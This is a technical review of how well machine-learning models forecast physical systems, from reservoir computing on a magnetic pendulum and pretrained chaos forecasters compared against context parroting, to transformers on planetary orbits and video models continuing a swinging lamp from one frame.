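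Zhang and Cornelius made the task as easy as they could. Each network had 300 internal numbers and only had to reproduce the single swing of the pendulum it was trained on, recorded at 4,000 points 0.02 time units apart. They tuned the network's settings separately for each release point and repeated the test with 100 random networks.

In the main example, the forecast error was as large as the motion itself when the warm-up was shorter than about 6 time units, or 300 steps, and dropped suddenly to a very small value when it was longer. With a warm-up slightly too short, one forecast oscillated wildly and never settled at any magnet.

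The drop in error came shortly before the bob lost the energy to cross between magnets. After that, the bob only makes smaller and smaller swings around one magnet. Release points with a longer erratic phase needed a longer warm-up, and doubling the network's size did not help. The catch-22 of the title is that a reservoir computer can predict the final magnet only when the warm-up data have nearly revealed it.

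### A variant that needs the right equations

*Next-generation reservoir computing* has no random network. It predicts the change in the state as a weighted sum of *features*, which are quantities calculated from the current state and a few earlier ones:

x(t+1) = x(t) + W · g(t)

Here g is the list of features, and training again fits only W. Zhang and Cornelius's model used at most four earlier states in their experiments, so the warm-up took at most four steps. Zhang and Cornelius compared several sets of features by the share of release points for which the model predicted the right magnet. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

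| Features | Right magnet |
| --- | --- |
| Products of up to five positions and velocities | Reliable only near the magnets |
| 1,000 randomly placed functions shaped like the magnetic force | 53.4% |
| The exact forces of the three magnets | 98.6% |
| The same forces, with the magnets misplaced by up to 1% of their spacing | Below 50% |

With the exact forces, the model reached 85% accuracy after training on a single swing. It predicted all three basins, although that swing ended at only one magnet.

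The exact forces help so much because they let the model imitate a standard numerical solution of the equations, which updates the velocity over a short time Δt by adding Δt times the acceleration. Every term of the acceleration is now among the features, so training only has to find the coefficients. The model needs only a short warm-up, but the researcher has to supply the hardest part of the mechanism.

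Training error poorly predicted whether a model would choose the right magnet. With the magnets 1 unit apart, the model with 1,000 functions had a training error of 0.0005 but chose the wrong magnet for nearly half the release points. Models with each kind of feature sometimes chose the wrong magnet even for swings in their training data. Small one-step errors had built up over the rollout, as in Schoukens and Ljung's example.

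The pendulum test is also unusually sensitive to small errors. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) points out that where basins are intertwined, a small error at a single step can push a forecast into the wrong basin. When Zhang and Cornelius simplified the basins by raising the bob further above the magnets, the force-shaped functions did much better, though the products of positions and velocities still failed. Some of the wrong forecasts may therefore come from rules that were nearly right.

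### Setting the internal state directly

A model may not need a long warm-up if it can work out the reservoir's internal state another way. In *Data-driven cold starting of good reservoirs*, Grigoryeva, Hamzi and colleagues (2024) learn a *starting map*, a function from a few observations to the internal numbers r.

The idea relies on Takens' theorem. If a system's state has q dimensions, 2q + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to identify that state. Under certain conditions, a reservoir that receives readings from the system for long enough *synchronises* with it, meaning that r comes to depend only on the system's state. A few readings therefore determine the state, which determines the r that a long warm-up would have produced.

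The method has four steps:

1. Train the reservoir's output layer in the usual way.
2. Feed the training series through the reservoir and record r at the end of each short window of 2q + 1 readings.
3. Train a second model to predict the recorded r from the readings in the window.
4. To make a forecast, use this second model to set r from the latest 2q + 1 readings, then let the reservoir run on its own output.

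Grigoryeva and colleagues tried this on simulations of the Brusselator, a two-variable model of an oscillating chemical reaction, and the Lorenz system, a simplified model of weather that has three variables and is chaotic. The reservoir received readings of only one variable. After an ordinary warm-up of 50 steps, it forecast both systems well. With 5 readings of the Brusselator or 7 of the Lorenz system, the ordinary method failed, but forecasts that used the starting map followed the true path closely. They showed example forecasts but did not report average errors over many test series.

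To check how accurate the map has to be, they also added random errors to the r it produced for ten windows from the Lorenz system, then forecast the next 100 steps. The mean squared error of the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the variance of the added errors, so a slightly inaccurate map worsens the forecasts only to a limited extent.

In these experiments, the ordinary method and the starting map used the same trained reservoir. The short warm-up therefore failed because r was wrong, while the rule the reservoir had learned was good enough. A tester who saw only the failure after 5 steps could easily have blamed the learned rule instead.

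Training the starting map requires long series from the system being forecast. *Tailored Forecasting from Short Time Series via Meta-learning* (2025) describes a way to forecast a new system from a short series alone. A second network learns from a library of long series from other systems, then uses the short series to set both r and the output layer.

A wrong r explains the pendulum failures less convincingly. Zhang and Cornelius's reservoirs received the full state at every step and had to repeat the swing they had trained on. If r also started at zero in the test, as it did in training, the warm-up reproduced the exact values of r used to fit the output layer, leaving a starting map nothing to correct. Next-generation reservoir computing has no separate internal state to set, yet it also failed without the right forces. So an inaccurate rule is the more likely cause. Grigoryeva and colleagues'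 experiments can't settle this, because each of their systems has only one attractor.

Reservoirs can also depend heavily on input from the right attractor in other tasks. *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing* (2026) studied reservoirs that store several patterns and recall one from a short cue. The reservoirs' basins are so interleaved that a reservoir's starting values hardly help to predict which pattern it will settle into. But recall becomes reliable once the cue exceeds a short duration, because the cue removes the influence of the starting values and steers the reservoir to the right pattern.

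### Copying the best match

Pretrained time-series models learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. The history that such a model receives is its *context*. The context shows the state of the system and is usually the model's only evidence about which system it is forecasting. With an empty context, even a perfect predictor could do little better than guess, so a more useful test is to shorten the context or to check whether the model uses it better than a simple rule does.

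Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, provide such a rule. They had noticed that Chronos, a pretrained model built like a language model, often forecast chaotic series by copying an earlier part of the context. Their algorithm does only this:

1. Take the last D readings of the context.
2. Measure how much they differ from each earlier stretch of D readings, leaving out the most recent stretches.
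3. Choose the stretch that differs least.
4. Copy everything that came after it, up to the end of the context, and repeat this copy until the forecast is long enough.

Suppose D is 2 and the context is 1, 4, 7, 3, 1, 5, 8, 2, 1, 4. The last two readings match the first two, so the forecast is 7, 3, 1, 5, 8, 2, 1, 4, and then the same eight numbers again. A persistence forecast would be 4 at every step.

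Zhang and Gilpin compared parroting with six pretrained models on 135 simulated chaotic systems of three to six variables, with 20 starting points for each. In the main test, the models received 512 readings, or about 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next ten Lyapunov times. They forecast each variable separately.

The table shows how long the forecasts remained usable, their mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time (in standard deviations), and how far the distribution of forecast values was from the true one. The last measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

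| Method | Usable for (Lyapunov times) | Error | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parroting | 2.15 | 0.233 | 0.122 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.297 | 0.173 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.440 | 0.345 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.377 | 0.354 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.491 | 0.346 |

Parroting also beat the other two models, Moirai and DynaMix, and used about a millionth of the computation Chronos did. Zhang and Gilpin then tried four more complex systems: a turbulent flow, heart recordings, electronic circuits and a group of coupled oscillators. Parroting was the only method in the top three for every system on every main measure, although some models beat it in individual cases. For the turbulent flow, for example, Moirai had an error of 0.382 and parroting 0.403.

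### Why copying scores well

Copying works in the short term because similar states develop similarly until the difference between them grows large. A longer context is likely to contain a closer match. On average, the distance to the best match shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the context and d is the dimension of the attractor, which can be a fraction. If d is 2, a context four times as long halves the distance. Since errors grow by a factor of e per Lyapunov time, halving the distance keeps the forecast usable for about 0.7 Lyapunov times longer (ln 2 ≈ 0.69). Across the systems they tested, Zhang and Gilpin found a correlation of about 0.85 between 1/d and the measured rate of improvement.

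At long range, no model can predict a chaotic system point by point. Researchers therefore compare statistics, such as how often the system visits each region and which frequencies its motion contains. A copied stretch is real data from the right attractor, so its statistics are about right if it is long enough. These measures ignore when each value occurs, so a forecast that repeats the same stretch forever can still score well. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) add in *Panda* that chaotic systems often come close to repeating themselves, which favours a method that repeats.

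Their training also puts some of the pretrained models at a disadvantage in these comparisons. Far beyond the predictable range, a copied value is unrelated to the true one, so its mean squared error is twice that of always forecasting the mean. A model trained to minimise squared error should therefore flatten out towards the mean at long range, as TimesFM and Time-MoE do. Their flat forecasts have a smaller squared error than copied values but don't reproduce the system's long-term statistics, so parroting's better scores on those statistics are weak evidence that these models have learned less about the system.

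Some long-term measures can distinguish copying from chaos. A copied forecast eventually repeats exactly, which a chaotic system never does, so small differences should not keep growing. Zhang and Gilpin made forecasts more than 300 Lyapunov times long and estimated how fast small differences grew in each. Across the systems, these rates correlated with the true rates at 0.47 for DynaMix and 0.34 for parroting. However, parroting did better on the dimension of the attractor, with a correlation of 0.72 compared with DynaMix's 0.52.

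Zhang and Gilpin write that a model that cannot beat parroting "arguably has failed to learn the underlying physics of the system". Chronos beat parroting when the context was short, and they suggest it did so by continuing the local trend. Chronos must therefore do more than copy, but continuing a trend doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism either. Parroting kept improving with longer contexts, while Chronos could use no more than 512 readings.

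### Models built for chaos

Panda is a pretrained model with 21 million parameters, trained only on simulated chaotic systems. Lai and colleagues created about 20,000 training systems by altering and combining known ones, and tested the model on about 9,300 more derived from known systems they had held out of training. Panda's short-term errors were lower than those of Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix. Its errors on unseen systems fell when the same amount of training data covered more systems, which suggests that it learned something general about how such systems behave.

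Panda loses its lead at long range. After 512 steps, its forecasts diverged from the true distribution by 3.93, compared with 4.72 for a version of Chronos further trained on the same systems. After 3,584 steps, Panda's divergence was 6.39 and Chronos's was 6.05. Lai and colleagues explain that Panda eventually drifts to the mean, while Chronos keeps copying. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports a similar drift for a simulated food chain. Panda predicted several cycles accurately but could not reliably detect whether the system would collapse.

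*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) presents DynaMix, a model built to reproduce a system's long-term behaviour. It has only about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 34 systems. On 54 other systems, with 2,000 readings of context, it reproduced long-term statistics better than Chronos, Panda and TimesFM, and it matched the strongest rivals on ten-step forecasts. In tests of different context lengths on the Lorenz system, 500 readings were often enough. DynaMix may have done worse than parroting in Zhang and Gilpin's test partly because it had to forecast each variable separately, although it is designed to use all of them together.

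Hemmer and Durstewitz also started forecasts from states outside the region that the context covered. They used the Selkov system, which has two variables and settles into a regular cycle. DynaMix still forecast the approach to the cycle correctly. Copying from the context can't do this because the forecast would return to the recorded path at the first step. This result is therefore better evidence that DynaMix has learned the mechanism than a high score on familiar states.

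### A one-number successor to parroting

Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified DynaMix step by step to find out which parts it needs. The result, DynaBase, can be written with a single adjustable number, α:

z(t+1) = c(next) + α · (z(t) − c(near))

z(t) is the current forecast, c(near) is the reading in the context closest to z(t), and c(next) is the reading that came after c(near). At α = 0, the model moves to c(next), which is parroting if each reading is a stretch of D values. At α = 1, it copies the change from c(near) to c(next), so the forecast keeps its distance from the recorded path.

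If α is slightly above 1, the distance grows at every step until a different reading becomes the closest. The forecast can then remain near the recorded path without repeating it, as in real chaos. At α = 1.01, the distance doubles in about 70 steps if the closest readings stay on the same stretch of the path.

The best α depends on the training objective. When Hemmer and colleagues minimised the one-step error on the 54 chaotic systems, α was mostly below 1 and the model behaved more like a copier. As with the driving planners, minimising one-step error favoured a shortcut. When they trained the model to match the shape of the attractor instead, α was typically about 1.01. The rates at which errors grew in the forecasts then correlated with the true rates at 0.90, compared with 0.18 after one-step training.

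DynaBase looks up the closest reading at every step and contains no equations for any particular system. It generally did best in a comparison with parroting, DynaMix, Panda and Chronos. A version with α, the one number it adds to parroting, fixed in advance at 1.006 performed about as well as models trained separately on each system. Since one extra number is enough to beat parroting, beating it is weak evidence that a model has learned the mechanism.

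DynaBase is weaker outside the context. In the Selkov system, it forecast the approach to the cycle wrongly at both α = 0 and α = 1. The forecast improved when Hemmer and colleagues refitted α to a short extra series that included such an approach, but it still did not fully match the true motion.

### Forecasts with known forcing

The systems so far had no outside input, or forcing. In *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems*, Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) added known forcing to DynaMix and DynaBase without retraining them. They treat the forcing as extra variables of the system, so DynaBase looks for a reading with a similar state and forcing. After each step, they replace the model's forecast of the forcing with the known value.

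One test used a Duffing oscillator, a type of nonlinear spring, in which a constant force pushes the system towards one of two resting positions. The force switched irregularly between two values during the context, then stayed at one of them. DynaBase settled at the right position and reproduced the oscillations on the way. TimesFM-3, a 2026 version of TimesFM, also moved towards the right position but missed the oscillations. This task is much easier than the magnetic pendulum because the model is given the force that determines the end state, and the context includes examples of both forces.

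The researchers also compared the models on electricity data and on recorded human movement, where labels such as "running" served as the forcing. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

| Data | Model | Mismatch in long-term distribution | Error at each time step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement | DynaBase | 0.2 | 30.2 |
| Movement | TimesFM-3 | 2.4 | 24.4 |
| Movement | Chronos-2 | 7.2 | 31.6 |
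| Electricity | DynaBase | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Electricity | TimesFM-3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Electricity | Chronos-2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

DynaBase produced the most realistic movement of the three, and Chronos-2 tended to freeze in a single pose. But TimesFM-3 had the smallest error at each time step on both data sets, so it is the better choice for someone who needs the value at a particular time. Hemmer and colleagues expect their models to do worse when the forcing goes beyond the range in the context. DynaBase would do worse because the closest reading would then come from a time when the system was under a different force.

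## Planetary orbits and the length of history a transformer sees

A single planet orbiting a star is much easier to predict than the magnetic pendulum, because its path is regular and small errors grow slowly. Several studies have used such orbits to test which of two correct solutions a model learns. Their models are transformers, networks built around attention, that predict a planet's next position from its past ones.

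### Two ways to predict a planet

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that a planet's orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. With the Sun at the origin, every point (x, y) on the orbit, at distance r from the Sun, satisfies

r = p − e₁x − e₂y

Three past positions are enough to find the constants p, e₁ and e₂, and more positions help average out errors. Kepler also found that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The next position is therefore the point on the ellipse where the line has swept out as much area as it did in the last step. This method doesn't require the star's mass or the concept of force.

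Isaac Newton's law of gravitation allows a prediction from only the last two positions:

q(t+Δt) ≈ 2q(t) − q(t−Δt) − Δt² · GM · q(t)/|q(t)|³

Here q is the planet's position relative to the star, Δt the time step, G the gravitational constant and M the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star.

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, with GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2. The errors for the next position are:

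| Prediction | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Copy the last position | 0.200 |
| Continue in a straight line | 0.040 |
| Straight line plus gravity | 0.0001 |

Two positions give the planet's position and velocity, which are its full state if the star's mass is known. If the measurements are also exact, the rest of the record adds no information.

### Accurate positions, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and successive positions were a week or six months apart. The table shows mean squared errors on new systems.

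| Forecast | 1 step ahead | 100 steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean position of the orbit | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| Last position, copied | 0.000116 | 0.0404 |
| Transformer | 0.000000019 | 0.000037 |

Copying alone explains about 99.8% of the variance one step ahead, but the transformer's lift over copying is above 0.999 at both ranges.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer, continuing its training on a small new data set that gave the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets. Its predictions of the force at the other points were poor.

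They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, none of them Newton's F ∝ m₁m₂/r². As a control, they used an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state and based each prediction on the two most similar training examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

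Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that. One of them is F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses. No planet in the data had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so this formula gives 0.54 for all of them. Since that is a constant, the search that produced the formula probably found no pattern.

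The oracle also had an unfair advantage. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass, because the simulated planets do not pull on one another and barely move their star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including the force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses. The search then returned another wrong law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

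### The inductive-bias probe

A few examples usually fit many patterns, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some of these patterns over others. If a transformer has learned to work with the Newtonian state (masses, relative position and relative velocity), it should also rely on that state when it learns a new quantity from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues' *inductive-bias probe* tests this in six steps:

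1. Choose 100 orbits and label one point on each with a weighted sum of the six numbers in its state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these 100 examples.
3. Repeat this with other orbits and weights to get 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs, and measure how far apart its predictions are for each pair of inputs.
5. Do the same with an oracle that receives the true state.
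6. Group the pairs by how close the oracle's predictions are, and check whether the transformer's predictions are similarly close.

The probe compares I(a, b) = −average of (m(a) − m(b))² for the transformer and the oracle. Here m(a) is one copy's prediction for input a, and the average is over the copies. A new input has no single correct prediction, because many functions fit 100 examples, so the probe checks only whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions. For the orbits, inputs with similar states often got different predictions, and some inputs with very different states got similar ones.

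Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a model may instead learn only the parts of the state that affect its next prediction. Transformers trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal moves. Yet when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board often had wrong pieces but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. The probe confirmed that models tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. Training on the next move rewards a model only for tracking what affects that move, and the same may be true of orbits.

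### Did the fine-tuning damage the model?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and attributed the original result to the fine-tuning. They left the trained transformer unchanged and used a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations fitted to a known quantity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the model's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had done part of the calculation.

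They found that fine-tuning weakened the network's record of speed and distance from the star. Every star in their fine-tuning data had the same mass, which they say made the network more likely to drop quantities it would need elsewhere. This may explain the failure on our own solar system, but it explains less of the failure on the 10,000 simulated systems, because Vafa and colleagues drew those stars' masses from the full range.

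The two methods also measure different things. Internò and colleagues show that the network contains information about the force. Vafa and colleagues test whether the network relies on the Newtonian state when it learns something new. A network that easily loses this information during fine-tuning has a weak bias towards it. Neither method shows how the network predicts positions.

### Shortening the history

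Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, made three changes to the way the transformer was trained.

- They used plain numbers for the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and a network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In their released model, a linear probe could recover a bin's place with an R² of only 0.86.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, errors built up over a rollout and often sent the planet into the sun or out to infinity.
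- They shortened the context, in steps, from 100 positions to two.

The width of the bins may also have made long histories more useful. Each bin was about 0.014 astronomical units wide, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At ten units from a star like the Sun, gravity bends a planet's path by about a hundredth of a bin in a week, so the last few positions show almost none of the curve and the model needs a longer stretch of the orbit.

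Liu and colleagues used simpler data than Vafa and colleagues. A single planet orbited a fixed star with GM = 1, and each record had 100 positions, 0.2 time units apart, covering one to nine orbits. The researchers then looked in the activations for the gravitational force and for the shape of the ellipse, including its length, width and direction. For each quantity, they report the best linear probe from any layer.

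| Quantity | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The paper concludes that a transformer with a short context learns Newton's solution and one with a long context learns Kepler's. The change between the two was gradual, although the paper calls it a phase transition. As the context grew, the force became steadily harder to read from the transformer and the ellipse became easier to read, so no single length separates the two solutions.

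Models with longer contexts also forecast more accurately, so choosing by forecast error would have favoured models that fit an ellipse. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a whole curve copes better with noise. With noise of 0.1 in each coordinate, the level that worked best in their rollout example, two positions 0.2 time units apart give each component of the velocity with a typical error of 0.7, while a planet at distance 1 moves at a speed of only about 1.

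### What two positions leave out

The experiment trained a new model for each context length, so the results show how a limit on history shapes what a network learns. They don't show how a trained model performs when a tester removes its history, as researchers have done with video models. Researchers could run such a test on the 100-position model, which has already been trained on some short records because training also scores the predictions near the start of each orbit.

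Two positions are also enough to determine the state, because the star's mass never changes. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the mass varies tenfold, so after the same two positions, one planet's path can bend towards its star ten times as much as another's. A model would need at least a third position to work out the mass. The success with two positions therefore depends on the simplified data.

Both models have enough information, even though their R² values differ. When the star's mass is known, two positions determine the whole ellipse, and the force depends only on the current position, which both models receive. The probes measure how directly the network represents each quantity.

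The two-position model probably does more than apply the simple formula for Newton's method. One of the most elongated orbits in the training range passes within 0.1 units of the star. The star's pull changes so much during a step from this closest point that the formula puts the planet 3.2 units from its true next position, although the whole orbit is only 1 unit long. An accurate model must correct for this error, but reading the force from its activations doesn't show how.

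### Adding a third body

Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force both correctly describe a planet orbiting a star, so no orbit of this kind can show that either is wrong. Their predictions differ when there is a third body. Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets and calculated the paths with Kepler's equation, so a model incurred no penalty in training for fitting ellipses.

Suppose a planet is moving in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1 when a brief encounter with a passing body increases its speed by 5%. The planet is now on an ellipse that takes it out to a distance of 1.23. Newton's method gets the first position after the encounter wrong. After that, its predictions are accurate again because the last two positions give the new velocity.

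An ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions is still based almost entirely on the old orbit. If a model kept following the old circle, its prediction would be 0.65 away from the planet when the planet reached the far side of its new orbit, about 18 steps later. A better curve fitter could recover quickly by giving recent positions more weight, so a fast recovery would be weaker evidence of force computation than a slow recovery would be of ellipse fitting.

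If the third body stays, Liu and colleagues' two-position model would fail as well. If the body has a hundredth of the star's mass and is 0.2 away from the planet, its pull is 0.01/0.2² = 0.25, a quarter of the star's pull at distance 1. Leaving it out causes an error of 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.01 in a single step. The model has learned the pull of one star in one place and has no input for another body. To predict this case, it would have to calculate each body's force separately and add them. The R² of 0.999 is therefore evidence that the model learned one star's pull, which is narrower than Newton's general law.

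With three bodies of comparable mass, the motion can be chaotic. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics*, simulated 160,000 triple-star systems close to the boundary between stable and unstable. They described each system's changing state by the shapes and angles of its two orbits, which would be constant for two bodies but drift when there are three. Successive samples were five outer orbital periods apart, much too far to predict the next one from the latest forces alone.

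Given 512 past samples, the pretrained model Panda forecast the next 128 about as well as a network trained on these systems. Panda's mean squared error was 0.222, and the trained network's was 0.212. Every model's error kept growing during rollouts of 512 steps.

Wan and colleagues also predicted which systems would stay together, and scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random stable system above a random unstable one. A standard method, XGBoost, scored about 0.85 from the starting conditions and 0.985 from the first 512 samples. The tasks were not identical, because without history the method had to predict whether all 32 slightly different copies of a system would survive. Still, the gap suggests that history also helps by shortening the calculation. The starting conditions largely determine what happens, but working it out takes many steps, and a record of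 the first 2,500 or so orbits contains the results of some of them.

### Quantities a model contains but does not use

A linear probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found the direction in the activations that best matched a conserved quantity, such as energy. They replaced the activations' value along that direction with the value from another state, then ran the network one step forward. Their measure, τ, is the correlation between the change in the output and the difference in the conserved quantity. It is near 1 if the output follows the replaced value and near 0 if it does not.

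| System and quantity | R² of the linear probe | τ, predicting the next state | τ, output trained on a conserved quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Planet, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Planet, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Liao and Cao attribute this to the networks receiving the full state. Position and velocity already determine the next step, so a network can predict it without using the energy. When they added an output trained to give a conserved quantity or an equivalent one, that output did respond to the replaced value.

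The near-zero values are weaker evidence than they look. More energy makes a pendulum swing faster, which shifts its next position left or right depending on which way it is swinging. These shifts could cancel out in a correlation even if the network used the energy. The network may also store several copies of a quantity, so changing one direction may not reveal that the network uses it. Liao and Cao accept this for their positive results, which they call lower bounds, but it also applies to the near-zero values. They partly addressed this for the pendulum by replacing up to 16 directions at once, which again had no clear effect.

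Another experiment compared 12 models, some of which relied on a shortcut. Under changed conditions, six models kept an accuracy of 1.00 and the other six fell to 0.14. A linear probe recovered the correct quantity from all 12 with an R² of 1.00, so it did not separate the two groups, but the replacement test did.

Being able to read a quantity from a video generator likewise does not show that the model uses it to produce the video. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, could read speed, momentum and gravity from three such models, but the only quantity they could change to steer the video was the direction in which a ball rolls.

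Once the star's mass is fixed, the length of an ellipse depends only on the planet's energy, so the quantities that Liu and colleagues read from the 100-position model are of the kind that Liao and Cao found readable but apparently unused. A replacement test could check both of Liu and colleagues' conclusions. If they are right, raising the force represented inside the two-position model by 10% should move the predicted position of a planet at distance 1 about 0.004 closer to the star. In the 100-position model, replacing the shape of the ellipse should move the prediction onto the new ellipse.

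## Video models asked to continue from a single frame

A photograph of a swinging lamp shows the lamp's position but not its velocity, so it leaves out half of the state. Many video models, called *image-to-video* models, start from a single image like this, usually with a text prompt, and generate the frames that follow. Some also accept a short clip, so a tester can supply the history or withhold it.

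In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li and colleagues asked six video models to continue from a single frame of a hanging lamp. They wanted to know whether a model that gets the motion wrong has learned the wrong rule or started from the wrong state.

### A lamp in an earthquake

In each video, an earthquake shakes the ceiling sideways and a lamp on a rigid rod swings in response. The lamp's angle from the vertical, θ, follows

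θ″ + 2ζω·θ′ + ω²·sin θ = −(u″/L)·cos θ

Here u is the sideways position of the ceiling, so its acceleration u″ is the forcing. L is an equivalent length that depends on how the lamp's mass is distributed, and ω² = g/L, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The damping is weak (ζ = 0.005). The training lamps had L between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, so a small swing takes 1.8 to 2.5 seconds.

The researchers rendered 5,206 training videos from 91 earthquake records and 15 simulated buildings. Each 12-second video shows one lamp, initially at rest, from the side against a black background. They adapted six models (Wan, Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos, Kandinsky and SANA) by training small additions to each network. The training loss measures only how well a model turns random noise into the right video, and has no term for gravity, energy or the equation of motion.

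The models generate video two seconds at a time. The first window starts from a single frame, and each later window receives the last two seconds of the model's own output, so the full video is a rollout. In training, the later windows received true history instead. Every window also receives data on the shaking during its two seconds, both as numbers and as a video of the ceiling with the lamp hidden.

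The model can infer little about the lamp's state from two seconds of shaking, far less than it could about a river's state from a year of weather. A swing takes about a minute to die down, so most of the lamp's motion in any two-second window comes from earlier shaking. The model therefore has to infer the lamp's state from the frames.

Before the training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards, Wan's average sideways error was 18.7 mm, just under the 20.4 mm that one pixel covers, on 400 unseen cases that included new earthquakes, buildings, lengths and objects.

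### Resonance, the arc and the period

A small average error doesn't show which parts of the physics a model has learned, because most of the motion is small, simple swings. The researchers therefore tested three effects, each requiring a more complete description of the lamp than the last.

**Resonance.** For small swings, the lamp's movement divided by the ceiling's is the size of

H = 1 + (D/L) · Ω² / (1 − Ω² + 2iζΩ)

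where Ω is the frequency of the shaking divided by the lamp's natural frequency, D is the distance from the pivot to the tracked point on the lamp, and i is the imaginary unit. If D equals L and damping is ignored, the ratio is 1/|1 − Ω²|. Shaking at half the natural frequency then moves the lamp 1.33 times as far as the ceiling, and shaking at twice the natural frequency moves it a third as far. Near Ω = 1, the lamp resonates and swings widely. All six models reproduced this pattern, with amplification at resonance within 6% of the true value.

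**The arc.** A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so a lamp that moves sideways by x relative to the pivot must also rise by

z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/(2D)

When a lamp hanging D = 1 metre below its pivot swings 30°, it moves 0.5 metres sideways and 0.13 metres up. The shaking is horizontal, so nothing in the input specifies this rise. The researchers measured how far each lamp strayed from its circular path, on a scale where 0 is a perfect arc and 1 is a lamp that never rises. Five models stayed below 0.5. SANA failed, reaching 0.64 for swings of 10° to 30°.

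**The period.** Small swings of a pendulum all take about the same time, because sin θ is close to θ. At 60°, sin θ is 17% smaller than θ, so gravity pulls the lamp back less strongly than the small-angle formula predicts, and the swing takes longer. The exact period is

T(θ₀) = T₀ · (2/π) · K(sin(θ₀/2)) ≈ T₀ · (1 + θ₀²/16)

where θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing in radians, T₀ the period of very small swings and K a standard function, the complete elliptic integral of the first kind. The period lengthens by 7.1% between swings of 10° and 60°. If small swings take two seconds, a lamp released from 60° completes about 5.6 swings in 12 seconds instead of 6.

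To measure this effect, Li and colleagues had the models continue from a lamp at rest at various angles, without any shaking. Their score is

η = (R(model) − 1) / (R(true) − 1)

where R is the period at a large angle divided by the period at 10°. A score of 1 is exact, and 0 means that the period doesn't depend on the size of the swing. A model whose period lengthens by 5% at 60° scores 0.05/0.071 = 0.70. Models pass if their median score is closer to 1 than to 0, so this is a fairly lenient test.

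The longer period was hard to learn from the training videos. It accounts for only 0.74% of the squared displacement of the swings, mostly in the 1.0% of windows where the lamp swings beyond 45°. At six windows per video, that 1.0% is still roughly 300 windows, so the effect did appear in training, though rarely.

### Two seconds of history or one frame

The researchers ran the period test in two ways. In the warm start, a model received two seconds of a true swing that ended at the release angle. In the cold start, it received only the last frame. A swinging lamp is momentarily still at its highest point, so the correct continuation is the same in both cases.

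| Model | Average sideways error on unseen cases (mm) | Longer period after 2 s of true history | Longer period from one frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan | 18.7 | Yes | In three of four seeds |
| Hunyuan | 22.3 | Yes | No, and no swing at all from 60° |
| Helios | 24.3 | Yes | No, and no swing at all from 60° |
| Cosmos | 24.9 | Yes | No |
| Kandinsky | 25.7 | Yes | No |
| SANA | 62.0 | Only at 45° | No |

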